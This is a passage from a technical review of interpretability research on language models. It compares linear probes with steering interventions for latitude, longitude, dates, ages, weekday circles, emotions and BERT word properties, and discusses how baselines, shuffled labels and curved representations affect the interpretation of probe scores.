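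Barenholtz made the gaps much larger by leaving out one of five continents at a time, or one of five periods with equal numbers of deaths. The table gives R² for all the held-out predictions pooled together.

| Source of the vectors | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | −0.52 | −0.89 | −0.11 |
| Word2Vec, averaged words | −0.40 | −0.94 | −0.16 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entities | −0.03 | −0.68 | −0.27 |
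| Pythia-2.8B | −0.31 | −0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.22 | −0.64 | 0.19 |

For places, every source does worse than predicting the mean. With the Americas left out, the Llama-2 probe's median error in longitude is about 150 degrees, which puts American places nearly on the opposite side of the globe. A probe trained on the other continents has seen very few places far west of Greenwich, so it has to extrapolate. If one straight direction in the embedding matched longitude everywhere, the probe could have found it on four continents and applied it to the fifth. The failure counts against such a direction, but it doesn't rule out a curved map. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives such curves from how often words occur together.

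The results for years are more favourable to the language models. The entity vectors match Llama-2 when the held-out people come from familiar periods, but on unseen periods their R² falls below zero, while Llama-2's is 0.19. That is low, though much of the loss comes from the earliest and latest periods, where the probe must extrapolate. For the three middle periods, which have training data on both sides, Llama-2's median errors are 133, 108 and 97 years, compared with 174, 156 and 183 for GloVe. This suggests that Llama-2's embeddings put periods in order to some extent, and more than the static vectors do.

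Barenholtz did not test the static vectors on the narrower tasks that held out a single country or century, where Llama-2 had done best. That comparison would show whether similar vocabulary in neighbouring countries and centuries is enough to predict the held-out places and dates. The study also did not include Llama-2-70B, the model with the most accurate maps, or any newer model.

### Axes drawn from a few examples

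A trained probe can learn geography from its thousands of labelled examples, so a method with almost no labels would leave less room for this. In September 2026, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, applied one to commercial embedding models, which return an output embedding for a text but give no access to their layers. They choose K pairs of examples from opposite ends of a property, such as late and early speeches, and add up the differences between their embeddings:

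d = (p₁ − q₁) + … + (p_K − q_K).

The score of any other text is the cosine similarity between its embedding and d. If the examples in each pair differed only in their dates, everything else would cancel and d would be a time direction.

The measure of success was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. On State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, with three seed pairs, τ was 0.79 for one model and 0.59 for another, so about 90% and 80% of the pairs were in the right order. For famous places, two seed pairs gave a τ of 0.615 for latitude and 0.795 for longitude. The Statue of Liberty was placed far from New York, possibly because it has many replicas or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

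The dates of the seeds matter. On daily news from May 2020 to October 2025, Feuerstein and colleagues compared randomly chosen seed days left in random order with randomly chosen seed days sorted into earlier and later ones. The sorted seeds gave much higher correlations, but the axis failed to reliably order dates before or after the seeds. A change in news topics would produce the same pattern, since the axis could run from the pandemic to whatever dominated the news later. Feuerstein and colleagues list this topical drift among the possible explanations, though in preliminary tests the ordering survived after they masked years, events and people's names.

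The approach comes from static word embeddings, where researchers have long used pairs of seed words, such as "safe" and "dangerous", to rank animals by danger. The rankings depend heavily on the seeds. In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, Erk and Apidianaki (2024) used GloVe vectors to rank words by properties such as size and danger, and found that seed words alone put 64% of word pairs in the right order on average. The seed-based axis for size, for example, placed ants and bees too high. Adding human ratings of some of the words raised the average to 80%.

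An axis built from a few pairs supports the claim that embeddings encode a property as a direction, and it requires much less supervision than a ridge regression. It does not show whether the model has learned a world model or only word associations, because static word vectors might order the same speeches and places nearly as well. Feuerstein and colleagues compared their rankings with the true order but not with rankings from static vectors.

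### Does Llama-2 use these directions?

Barenholtz's comparison covers what a probe can decode, but leaves out the experiments on whether the model uses that information. Gurnee and Tegmark began these experiments by searching the MLPs of Llama-2 for the neurons whose input weights, which form a direction in the embedding space, were most similar to the probe directions. They found several neurons that track latitude, longitude or date across all the kinds of entity in a dataset. In the 7B model, the activation of neuron 3610 in layer 19 has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. This is evidence that a direction corresponds to release date, but it doesn't support the coordinate claim, because the neuron responds to a weighted sum of all 4,096 dimensions of the embedding.

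Gurnee and Tegmark then fixed this neuron at different values while the model completed sentences saying that a famous work "was written in 19". The predicted decade changed for all three works they show (a song, a film and a book). They used nine other neurons from the same layer for comparison. They also set four neurons to zero, one at a time, and listed the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, these were mainly passages about Europe, such as a sentence calling Mount Etna one of Europe's tallest active volcanoes. For the other space neuron, all ten passages concerned climate, and several included codes from the Köppen climate classification. That neuron may respond to climate, which varies with latitude, rather than to location itself. For the two time neurons, the predictions that worsened most were mostly in song and album titles.

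*More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger intervention on places in other models. One was GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, which had to complete sentences about which country a city is in. At layer 12, Chen and colleagues changed the city's embedding in small steps so that a probe read its coordinates more or less accurately. More accurate coordinates raised the model's accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while less accurate ones lowered it to nearly zero. They suggest that the model was already close to its best performance. But the two changes also differ in size. Steps towards the right coordinates shrink as the probe's error shrinks, while steps away from them can continue without limit, and any embedding will stop working if moved far enough.

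In a more specific test, Chen and colleagues moved Tokyo's embedding towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, as expected if the model uses these coordinates, but the predicted country did not change. The scores came from a separate classifier trained on the model's last layer, so the test shows an effect on later embeddings but does not show whether the model's own answer would change.

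The best evidence that the model uses these representations comes from release dates in Llama-2-7B. Modell used the same dataset of songs, films and books to estimate how the embedding changes with release year, which gave a steering vector for every year from 1950 to 2020. Modell then added these vectors to the embedding of the title's last token, one year and one layer at a time, for 1,400 works, and recorded the release year the model gave. The answers shifted towards the chosen year. General damage to the embedding can't explain this, because different vectors moved the answers to different years, and the model still nearly always answered with a year unless the target was in the 1950s. Steering worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and had no effect from layer 20 onwards, presumably because attention has already passed the date on to later tokens by then.

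Modell's vectors may contain more than the year. The method assumes that a work's other properties are independent of its release date, but songs from 1975 also share genres, performers and vocabulary, so a vector estimated from them will include some of these similarities. The experiment shows that Llama-2's answer depends on this direction, but it doesn't separate the year from other things associated with that era.

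## Age and birth year in language models: shape and effect

Modell used a separate steering vector for each year to change the release years that Llama-2 gave for songs, films and books. If the years lay along a straight line, a single vector would be enough, scaled up or down. Along a curve, the direction of change differs from one decade to the next. The same applies to age, so the shape affects what happens when researchers push an embedding towards a greater age. A high R² does not establish the shape, because a linear probe can fit a gently curved arrangement almost perfectly.

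### Ages stated in a prompt

In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) gave five language models sentences such as "He is 20 years old", varying the age from 1 to 100 and the subject between "he", "she" and "someone". They reduced each embedding at each layer to two numbers with UMAP, a method for plotting high-dimensional data that tries to keep close neighbours together. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the age from those two numbers.

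| Model | R², best layer | R², average over layers | R², last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.3-70B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

These figures describe the UMAP drawing and only indirectly the embeddings, because UMAP can bend a straight line or cut it in two. If a drawing showed the ages in perfect order, evenly spaced around an almost closed circle, the linear fit would have an R² of 6/π², or about 0.61. The low last-layer figures for Gemma3-27B and Qwen-32B could therefore come from a bent drawing of perfectly ordered ages. Qwen's figure also has an uncertainty of ±0.37. A ridge regression on the full embeddings, scored on ages left out of training, would test the direction claim properly.

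The prompts also state the age, so the models did not have to infer it. The R² reaches 1.00 at layer 1 of GPT-OSS-120B and layer 3 of Llama3.3-70B, which suggests that much of the order comes from the embeddings of the number tokens. A harder test would use clinical notes or conversations that mention a retirement or a school exam but no age.

At layer 37 of Llama3.3-70B, the line of ages breaks between 17 and 18. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to separate teenagers from adults. This is plausible because the break falls at the legal age of adulthood in many countries and appears with all three sentence subjects. But UMAP can exaggerate gaps, so the width of the break is weak evidence. One could test whether the break is real by comparing the distance between 17 and 18 in the full embeddings with the distances between 16 and 17 and between 18 and 19.

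The study also describes nine stages of each of four diseases, from healthy to dead, with one sentence per stage. In the drawings, late stages often curve back towards the healthy state. At most layers, stage 7 of Parkinson's disease is closer to the healthy state than stages 3 to 6 are. A simpler explanation may be the wording, since the sentences for healthy ("Someone is healthy with no symptoms") and stage 7 ("Someone is unable to walk without assistance") both use "is", while those for stages 2 to 6 all use "has" or "experiences". One sentence per stage is not enough to separate the effect of the disease's course from that of the grammar.

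### From word counts to circles and curves

Engels, Michaud and colleagues had already found curved arrangements without relying on UMAP. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), they used sparse autoencoders to find circles of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. A circle needs two dimensions because no single direction can put Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday while keeping the other days in order.

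Ages and years do not wrap around, so it is less obvious why they should curve. Karkada and colleagues derive both kinds of shape from word counts. They begin with a table of how strongly each pair of words is associated,

M_ij ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)),

where P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that models such as Word2Vec learn the main eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector is a list of values, one per word, that keeps its proportions when the table multiplies it. The factor by which it grows is the eigenvalue. Each main eigenvector supplies one axis of the embedding, and a word's coordinate on that axis is its value in the list times the square root of the eigenvalue.

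The central assumption is that the association between two words on a scale depends only on the distance between them. January and March, for example, should be as strongly associated as June and August. If word i has position xᵢ, this means M_ij = C(xᵢ − xⱼ) for some function C. Now take a list of values that follows a wave, cos(kxⱼ), which completes a whole number of turns around the cycle. Multiplying it by the table gives

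Σⱼ C(xᵢ − xⱼ) cos(kxⱼ) = [Σ_d C(d) cos(kd)] cos(kxᵢ),

where d runs over all the gaps around the cycle. To see this, write xⱼ as xᵢ − d and expand the cosine. The sine terms cancel because the association is the same in both directions. The bracket is the same for every word, so the cosine wave is an eigenvector, and the sine wave is another with the same eigenvalue. A word's coordinates on this pair of axes are proportional to cos(kx) and sin(kx), which puts the words on a circle.

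As an example with invented numbers, suppose each season has an association of 2 with itself, 1 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season, so the row for spring is (2, 1, 0, 1). Multiplying the table by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (2, 0, −2, 0), and multiplying it by (0, 1, 0, −1) gives (0, 2, 0, −2), so both original lists are eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of 2. After scaling, they give the coordinates (1, 0) for spring, (0, 1) for summer, (−1, 0) for autumn and (0, −1) for winter, which lie on a circle in calendar order.

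Longer cycles have additional pairs of axes with higher-frequency waves. These axes usually have smaller eigenvalues and add ripples to the circle. On a scale with two ends, such as historical years, the waves do not complete whole turns, and the words lie along an open curve. Places, which have two coordinates, form a curved sheet. The predicted shapes closely match word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal embeddings of a language model.

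They are also hard to destroy. When Karkada and colleagues deleted all the associations between months from the Wikipedia table, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The study excluded May because the word has other meanings. The use of words such as "ski" and "beach" also varies with the seasons, so each month's associations with them are enough to place it on the circle.

A linear probe can still recover a position from such a curve by adding waves together. For many evenly spaced points around a year, the maximum R² for predicting position between 1 January and 31 December is 0.61 with the slowest pair of waves alone, the same as for the circle of ages. It rises to 0.76 with two pairs, 0.89 with five and 0.94 with ten. On an open curve, the slowest wave alone can reach about 0.99 if associations extend across the whole scale. The high R² for dates in Llama-2 is therefore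 compatible with a curve.

Karkada and colleagues don't test ages, but if their assumption held for them, ages should form a smooth open curve. A real break at 18 would violate the assumption, because a legal threshold makes one position on the scale special. Since the shapes also appear in static word embeddings, finding one in a language model is not evidence that the model has learned anything beyond word associations.

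### The space between the weekdays

A smooth curve through a set of embeddings also passes through points where no embedding lies. Engels and colleagues reported that the weekday circle represents time as continuous. If so, those points would have a meaning, such as late on Monday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the embeddings for each weekday, fitted a closed curve through the seven averages and moved embeddings around it in equal steps.

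With steering at layer 2, the output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between, like a staircase with seven steps. Steering at layer 28, close to the output, gave a smoother response. The model has few layers left to process a change made that late, so the smoothness may not indicate a continuous circle, although an earlier study had taken such smoothness as evidence for one.

Clock times in sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Monday" moved the weekday embeddings at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring weekdays are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Gupta and colleagues then had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday halfway to its neighbour changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a different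 direction, which separates late times from early ones, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore uses a direction for the time of day that is nearly at right angles to the weekday circle.

Sentences that express uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", did not fill the gaps between days on the circle either. They moved the embedding towards the circle's centre and hardly along its circumference.

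The result may be specific to weekdays, which take only seven values. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous properties such as colour for later work. Part of the staircase also arises because the weekday names are separate output tokens. But most texts give ages and birth years as whole numbers too, so a point halfway between 20 and 21 on a fitted curve may not represent an age of 20 and a half.

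Researchers also dispute whether models calculate with the circle. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use it to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In 2026, Sheridan Feucht and colleagues reported that Llama can represent such concepts in a circle but still calculate by ordinary base-10 addition.

### Shifting a birth year

Marinescu and colleagues tested whether a stated age affects a model's answers by copying activity from one run into another. Both prompts described a patient with the same memory problems, but the expected answer was dementia for a 75-year-old and epilepsy for a 5-year-old. Since the prompts differ only in the age, the age must be responsible if copying one layer's attention and MLP outputs produces the other prompt's answer. The copy includes everything the layer computed from the age, so the method can identify a layer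 that matters but can't test whether a particular direction within it does.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, tested directions in embedding space. They asked Llama 2 13B questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" For each of six numeric properties, they took 1,000 well-known people or places and saved the embedding of the name's last token about 30% of the way through the layers. They used these embeddings to predict the number the model gave, whether or not it was correct.

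They used partial least squares to find directions. In its basic form, this method gives each dimension a weight proportional to its covariance with the property, w₁ ∝ Hᵀy, where H holds the embeddings and y the values, both with their averages subtracted. It then removes what this direction explains and finds the next one. Seven directions were enough for an R² of 0.91 on birth year. R² was at least 0.79 for the other properties except elevation, where it was 0.43. With shuffled labels, the method found nothing predictive. Two to six directions usually gave 95% of the best R² for a property, so the information lies in a small subspace with more than one dimension.

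To test the use claim, Heinzerling and Inui added multiples of one direction at a time to the embeddings of names they had not used in the fitting. They did this in five neighbouring layers and on up to four tokens. The table shows some of the birth years the model then gave for Popper, who was born in 1902. Shifts of 1 and −1 correspond to the ends of the range they found in the training data.

| Shift | Answer, direction 1 | Answer, direction 5 |
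|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.1 | 1887 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.1 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
| 0.7 | 1941 | 1968 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |

Shifting along direction 1 or direction 5 changes the answer, mostly as expected. Direction 1 is more closely related to birth year across people than any other direction, but direction 5 changes the answer for Popper's birth year more steadily. The Spearman correlation between the shift and the answer is 0.98 for direction 5 and 0.91 for direction 1.

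Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the values, so it can be high even when the size of the change makes no sense. The model put the population of Zittau, a small German town, at 40,000. The first step up raised this to 10 million, and later steps raised it to 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion, yet the correlation was 0.98. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the answers jump to numbers that are common in the training text, such as the populations of China and the Earth.

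Averaged over 100 people or places per property, the correlation was 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. It was 0.88 for elevation, even though elevation had by far the lowest R². So how well a set of directions predicts a property is a poor guide to how steadily moving along them changes the model's answer.

Moving a person along the birth-year direction also shifted the model's stated year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of that shift is appropriate, since people born later tend to die later. But side effects were common across all the properties, with an average correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.85 for intended effects. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the two averages were closer, at 0.53 and 0.65. Heinzerling and Inui's explanation is that some of these directions represent small and large numbers in general, which the model converts into years or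 metres depending on the question. The experiment is good evidence that the model uses these directions, but weaker evidence that the birth-year direction represents birth year specifically.

### The best probe and the best push

A direction can predict a property perfectly and still be the wrong one to push along. Suppose an embedding's first dimension is age plus blood pressure and its second is blood pressure alone:

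h = (a + b, b),

with a and b independent. The perfect probe for age is w = (1, −1), because (a + b) − b = a. But if a patient becomes one unit older and blood pressure stays the same, the embedding changes by (1, 0). A researcher who adds the probe's weights, (1, −1), instead gets the embedding of a patient who is two units older and has blood pressure one unit lower. The probe needs the second dimension to cancel the blood pressure, whereas an edit should leave that dimension alone.

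In this example, the average embedding of older patients minus that of younger patients points along (1, 0). This difference of class means is the usual alternative to a probe direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two, along with the directions in between, for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. They used the family

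w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference of class means and Σ measures how the embeddings vary within each class. A small λ cancels unrelated variation, as (1, −1) does. As λ grows, w_λ approaches Δμ. A ridge regression on yes-or-no labels gives directions from the same family, because Hᵀy is then proportional to Δμ. Researchers normally choose the ridge penalty for accurate prediction, so they may be choosing a poor direction for steering.

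Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally. The best probes had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ, but steering worked best with directions closer to Δμ in all six combinations of model and property. The table shows the steering effect of a direction near the best probe as a share of the effect of Δμ. "Matched texts" means that the probe and the steering used the same kind of text.

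| Property | Model | Ordinary texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 1.00 | 0.54 |

For truthfulness, the probe direction is much weaker in two of the three models. Gemma's 1.30 comes mainly from Δμ losing about two thirds of its effect when the prompts changed. For sentiment, the table slightly understates how well the probes steer. With ordinary texts, the direction that predicted best in each model steered about as well as Δμ.

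The angle between the probe direction and Δμ explains much of the weak effect of pushing along the probe direction. Near the best probe, the cosine between the two is only 0.25 to 0.46. If the output responds only to the part of a push that lies along Δμ, then for truthfulness in Llama, pushing along the probe direction should have 0.38 times the effect of pushing along Δμ. The measured ratio is 0.21.

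These results come from yes-or-no properties and from probes calculated with a formula rather than trained step by step, so they may not carry over exactly to birth years. The difference of means is also not always the best choice. Its counterpart for a numeric property is the first direction of partial least squares, and another direction moved Popper's birth year more steadily. Still, if pushing along a probe's weights does not change the output, that is only weak evidence that the model does not use the property.

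The distinction also affects comparisons between models, such as the transfer of health classifiers between wearable-sensor models, because successful transfer of a classifier does not guarantee that steering will transfer too. Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions from one language model to another using a linear map fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance AUC. The transferred differences of means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 cases. The map may account for part of that loss, since it fitted the test texts less well than neutral ones.

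Pushing a model's activations along a single direction can also fail if the property lies along a curve. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested difference-of-means vectors for 36 kinds of behaviour in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The vectors worked more reliably when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. If ages lie along a curve, the direction from 20 to 30 differs from the direction from 70 to 80, so one vector for "older" would fit both badly. Braun did not test numeric properties.

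### Pushes that fade

Even when an intervention changes an embedding as intended, the change may not persist to the output. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Linear probes predicted these ratings from the story's layer 9 embeddings, computed before the model read any question about emotions, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

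Adding the weights of the happiness probe at a single layer did not change the ratings. Bigelow and colleagues used probes at later layers to track the effect of the added weights, and found that it appeared at the chosen layer but disappeared within a few more. When they added the weights across a span of seven layers, the effect lasted and the ratings changed. Adding a difference of means changed the ratings even at a single layer.

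They conclude that later layers correct the intervention. The later probes might also have missed part of the change, if those layers represent happiness along other directions, but this can't explain why the ratings stayed the same. In either case, an experiment that edited only the probe direction at one layer would have wrongly suggested that the model does not use this information. Heinzerling and Inui edited five layers at once to counteract this kind of self-repair.

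The effects also spread to related emotions. Steering towards sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Steering with differences of means had smaller side effects than steering with probe weights, but also a smaller maximum effect on the intended emotion.

### Checking directions in a robot simulator

Researchers can't easily tell how large an effect a push should have on a language model. With a simulated robot, they can measure the effect by running the model's movements and recording where each object ends up. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* with OpenVLA-OFT, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The task was to put two mugs on two plates.

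A linear probe on the last-layer embeddings predicted the mugs' current coordinates with an R² of 0.58 to 0.97. It was worse at predicting their coordinates after the robot's next eight actions, with an R² of 0.64 and 0.62 for the two heights. A probe that also received the planned actions, and could let their effects vary with the situation, reached 0.95 and 0.96 for those heights.

Jeong and colleagues then pushed the embedding the same distance along each of several directions. The ground truth is the direction that changes each quantity fastest, taken from the simulator. The table gives the median change in millimetres between a backward push and a forward push, so a positive number means the quantity changed as intended.

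| Intended change | Simulator's direction | Probe combined with output network | Action probe alone | Current-value probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise gripper | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.4 | −4.2 |
| Raise white mug | 12.9 | 12.9 | 2.1 | −2.2 |
| Raise yellow-and-white mug | 11.6 | 11.2 | 5.5 | −2.1 |
| White mug closer to plate | 12.3 | 11.9 | 7.6 | −11.3 |
| Yellow-and-white mug closer to plate | 12.4 | 12.2 | 9.2 | 3.5 |
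| Gripper closer to white mug | 9.0 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Gripper closer to yellow-and-white mug | 9.4 | 9.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

The action probe's own direction achieved at most three quarters of the possible effect, and almost none for the gripper's height. The successful direction came from combining the probe with the model's output network, which turns the embedding into actions. If J is the derivative of the actions with respect to the embedding, and g is the derivative of the probe's prediction with respect to the actions, the chain rule gives the direction Jᵀg, which had a cosine of 0.98 to 1.00 with the simulator's direction. So the probe had accurately learned the effects of the actions, but its weights did not show how the embedding produces those actions.

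The negative numbers in the last column can be consistent with the use claim. A random push changed the gripper's height by only about 0.6 mm, so the −4.2 mm change is probably a real effect of the direction. A control system that receives too high a reading of the gripper's height should lower the gripper. A researcher therefore has to work out in advance how the output should change. For example, if a language model uses the age direction, pushing a person's embedding towards a greater age should make the model give an earlier birth year.

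## Word properties and donor age, compared with shuffled labels and simple baselines

The researchers in the robot study used a simulator to find the largest effect that a push could have. Probe scores need similar reference points. Two groups provided them in 2026, one for word properties in BERT and the other for blood donors' ages in models of single cells.

### Properties that people list for words

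In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what people know about a word from BERT's input embedding, before attention adds any context. They conclude that this method, called property inference, does not show what embeddings contain. The experiments come from the group's earlier work, and *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) describes them in more detail.

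The ground truth consists of three sets of human judgements, each named after its lead author:

- McRae covers 541 concrete nouns and 2,526 properties. A raven, for example, is a bird, an animal and a scavenger. Thirty people wrote down properties for each noun on ten blank lines, and only properties that at least five of them listed went into the dataset, according to *Conceptual Structure within and between Modalities*.
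- Buchanan covers 4,436 words, including verbs and adjectives, and 3,981 properties. It breaks phrases into single words, so "found in kitchens" becomes "found" and "kitchen".
- Binder covers 535 words, which people rated from 0 to 6 on 65 properties, such as how strongly a word relates to taste or brightness. Abdelhalim and colleagues use 62 of these properties.

The first two tables are sparse. A McRae noun has 13.4 properties on average, so more than 99% of the cells in the McRae table are zero. The Binder table has a rating in every cell.

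To predict the properties, the group used partial least squares, as Heinzerling and Inui did for birth years, but with one set of directions, or components, for all the properties. The group fitted the regression on nine tenths of the words, scored it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every word had been in the test set once. On McRae, increasing the number of components from 25 to 300 raised the score on the training words from 0.33 to 0.79, but the score on held-out words stayed at about 0.25. Herasimchyk and colleagues note that earlier studies often used 50 to 300 components.

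For the sparse tables, the score is F1@10. The researcher takes the ten properties with the highest predicted values and counts how many are on the word's list. If h of them are, and the list has n properties, then

F1 = 2h / (10 + n).

For a word with 14 listed properties, three correct predictions out of ten give a score of 6/24, or 0.25. For the Binder ratings, the score is the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

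### The highest and lowest scores to expect

Abdelhalim and colleagues estimated a ceiling by predicting each property table from itself. The input contains the answer, so any shortfall must come from the method. The shortfall is large for the sparse tables, partly because a few components cannot represent thousands of properties. Also, 67% of the McRae properties each belong to only one noun. When that noun is in the test set, no noun in the training set has the property.

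They also ran the regression with two kinds of meaningless labels. The random version replaces each value in the table with a random number. The shuffled version gives each word the same number of properties as before, but the wrong ones.

| Dataset | Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels | Random labels | Ceiling | Real labels' position between shuffled and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
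| McRae | F1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 88% |
| Buchanan | F1 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 75% |
| Binder | Correlation | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 73% |

In Abdelhalim and colleagues' own figures, shuffled labels do far better than random ones but reach only a third to two fifths of the score for real labels. This contradicts their statement that the shuffled labels reached "nearly the same scores" as the real ones. The last column, calculated from the others, places the real-label score on a scale where the shuffled score is 0% and the ceiling is 100%. This scale is only a rough guide, because neither measure adds up in this simple way, but on all three datasets the real labels are much closer to the ceiling than to the shuffled labels. The results justify subtracting something from the real-label score, but not dismissing it.

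The ceiling does support one of the group's warnings. BERT scores 0.25 on McRae and 0.18 on Buchanan, but this doesn't necessarily mean that BERT's embeddings contain more information about the McRae properties. The ceiling is also higher for McRae, so the method could account for much of the gap. Abdelhalim and colleagues go further and treat a score close to the ceiling as a sign that the method determines the result. Such a score is at least as much a sign that the embeddings contain the information, since the method predicts the McRae properties almost as well from the embeddings as from the properties themselves.

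### Why meaningless labels still score

A probe can get part of its score on a sparse table without using the embedding. Suppose each word has 14 listed properties, and ten properties each apply to 15% of the words. A probe that predicts those ten for every word gets 1.5 right on average, which gives an F1 of 3/24, or about 0.13. Most properties in a sparse table are so rare that the few common ones are the best guess for almost any word.

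Guessing common properties works on shuffled labels only if those properties remain common after the shuffle. Herasimchyk and colleagues describe the shuffle as a random choice from all possible properties. If every McRae property were equally likely, ten guesses about a held-out noun would include about 0.05 correct ones on average (10 × 13.4 / 2,526), and the F1 would be below 0.01 whatever the embedding contained. The reported F1 of 0.10 therefore suggests that either the shuffle kept the properties' frequencies or some information leaked between training and test words. A baseline that always names the most common properties would show how much of the score comes from frequency alone, but neither paper includes one.

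A probe can also get part of its score on the Binder ratings without distinguishing between words. If people rate most words higher for vision than for taste, a probe can predict each property's average rating for every word and still get a positive correlation. The group also tried replacing each rating with the difference in length between the word and the property's name, which has nothing to do with meaning. The correlation was still 0.71, almost the same as for the real ratings, probably for the same reason. For example, the properties "taste", "bright" and "audition" have 5, 6 and 8 letters, so the differences are 2, 3 and 5 for "dog" and 0, 1 and 3 for "raven". The order is the same for most short words, so a probe could predict it without telling them apart.

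Word length is also a real property that BERT may well encode, so these labels are a poor substitute for labels that carry no information. A better score for the Binder ratings would correlate the predicted and actual ratings across words, separately for each property. A probe that gave every word the same ratings would then get no credit.

Herasimchyk and colleagues also used a measure on which shuffled labels seem to do no better than chance. For each word, they found the ten words with the most similar properties and counted how many were also among the ten closest to the word's predicted properties. With real labels, the share was 0.37 for McRae, 0.18 for Buchanan and 0.56 for Binder. With shuffled labels, it was 0.19, 0.02 and 0.19, which is what chance would give if the neighbours came from the same test set. A McRae test set is a tenth of the data, or 54 nouns, so ten random guesses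 among the other 53 would find about 19% of the neighbours. For Buchanan, with about 444 words in each test set, the figure is 2%. Abdelhalim and colleagues call the shuffled labels' results on this measure "competitive", but the real labels score about two to nine times as high.

### Similar words or separate properties?

Both papers conclude that the regression captures which words are alike and not which properties they have. With a linear probe, the two are hard to separate. The weights from ridge regression or partial least squares are always a combination of the training embeddings, w = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ, so the prediction for a new word with embedding h (leaving out the constant) is

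w·h = Σᵢ αᵢ(hᵢ·h).

The probe's prediction for a new word is a sum over the training words, in which each word counts according to how similar its embedding is to the new word's. A probe can therefore predict that ravens have feathers because the embedding of "raven" resembles those of "crow" and "owl". The formula holds for every such probe, including accurate ones for age or latitude, so it does not refute the direction claim.

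A stricter test would use cases where the probe can't get the answer from similarity between words. For example, a researcher could train a probe for size on tools and furniture, with no animals, and check whether it ranks an elephant above a mouse. Leaving whole countries out of the training data for a latitude probe works the same way.

In its last control, the group replaced each McRae noun's categories with random ones and left its other properties unchanged. A raven, for example, might become a fruit, a musical instrument and a building. The F1 fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, or about 0.2 fewer correct properties per noun. The group concludes that the regression is insensitive to meaning, but the nouns kept all their other properties, which the regression could still predict from BERT's embeddings. The result does show that a score averaged over all properties is poor evidence about any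 one kind, so the 0.25 cannot support a claim that BERT encodes categories. Testing that claim would require scoring the categories alone, with true and with random labels.

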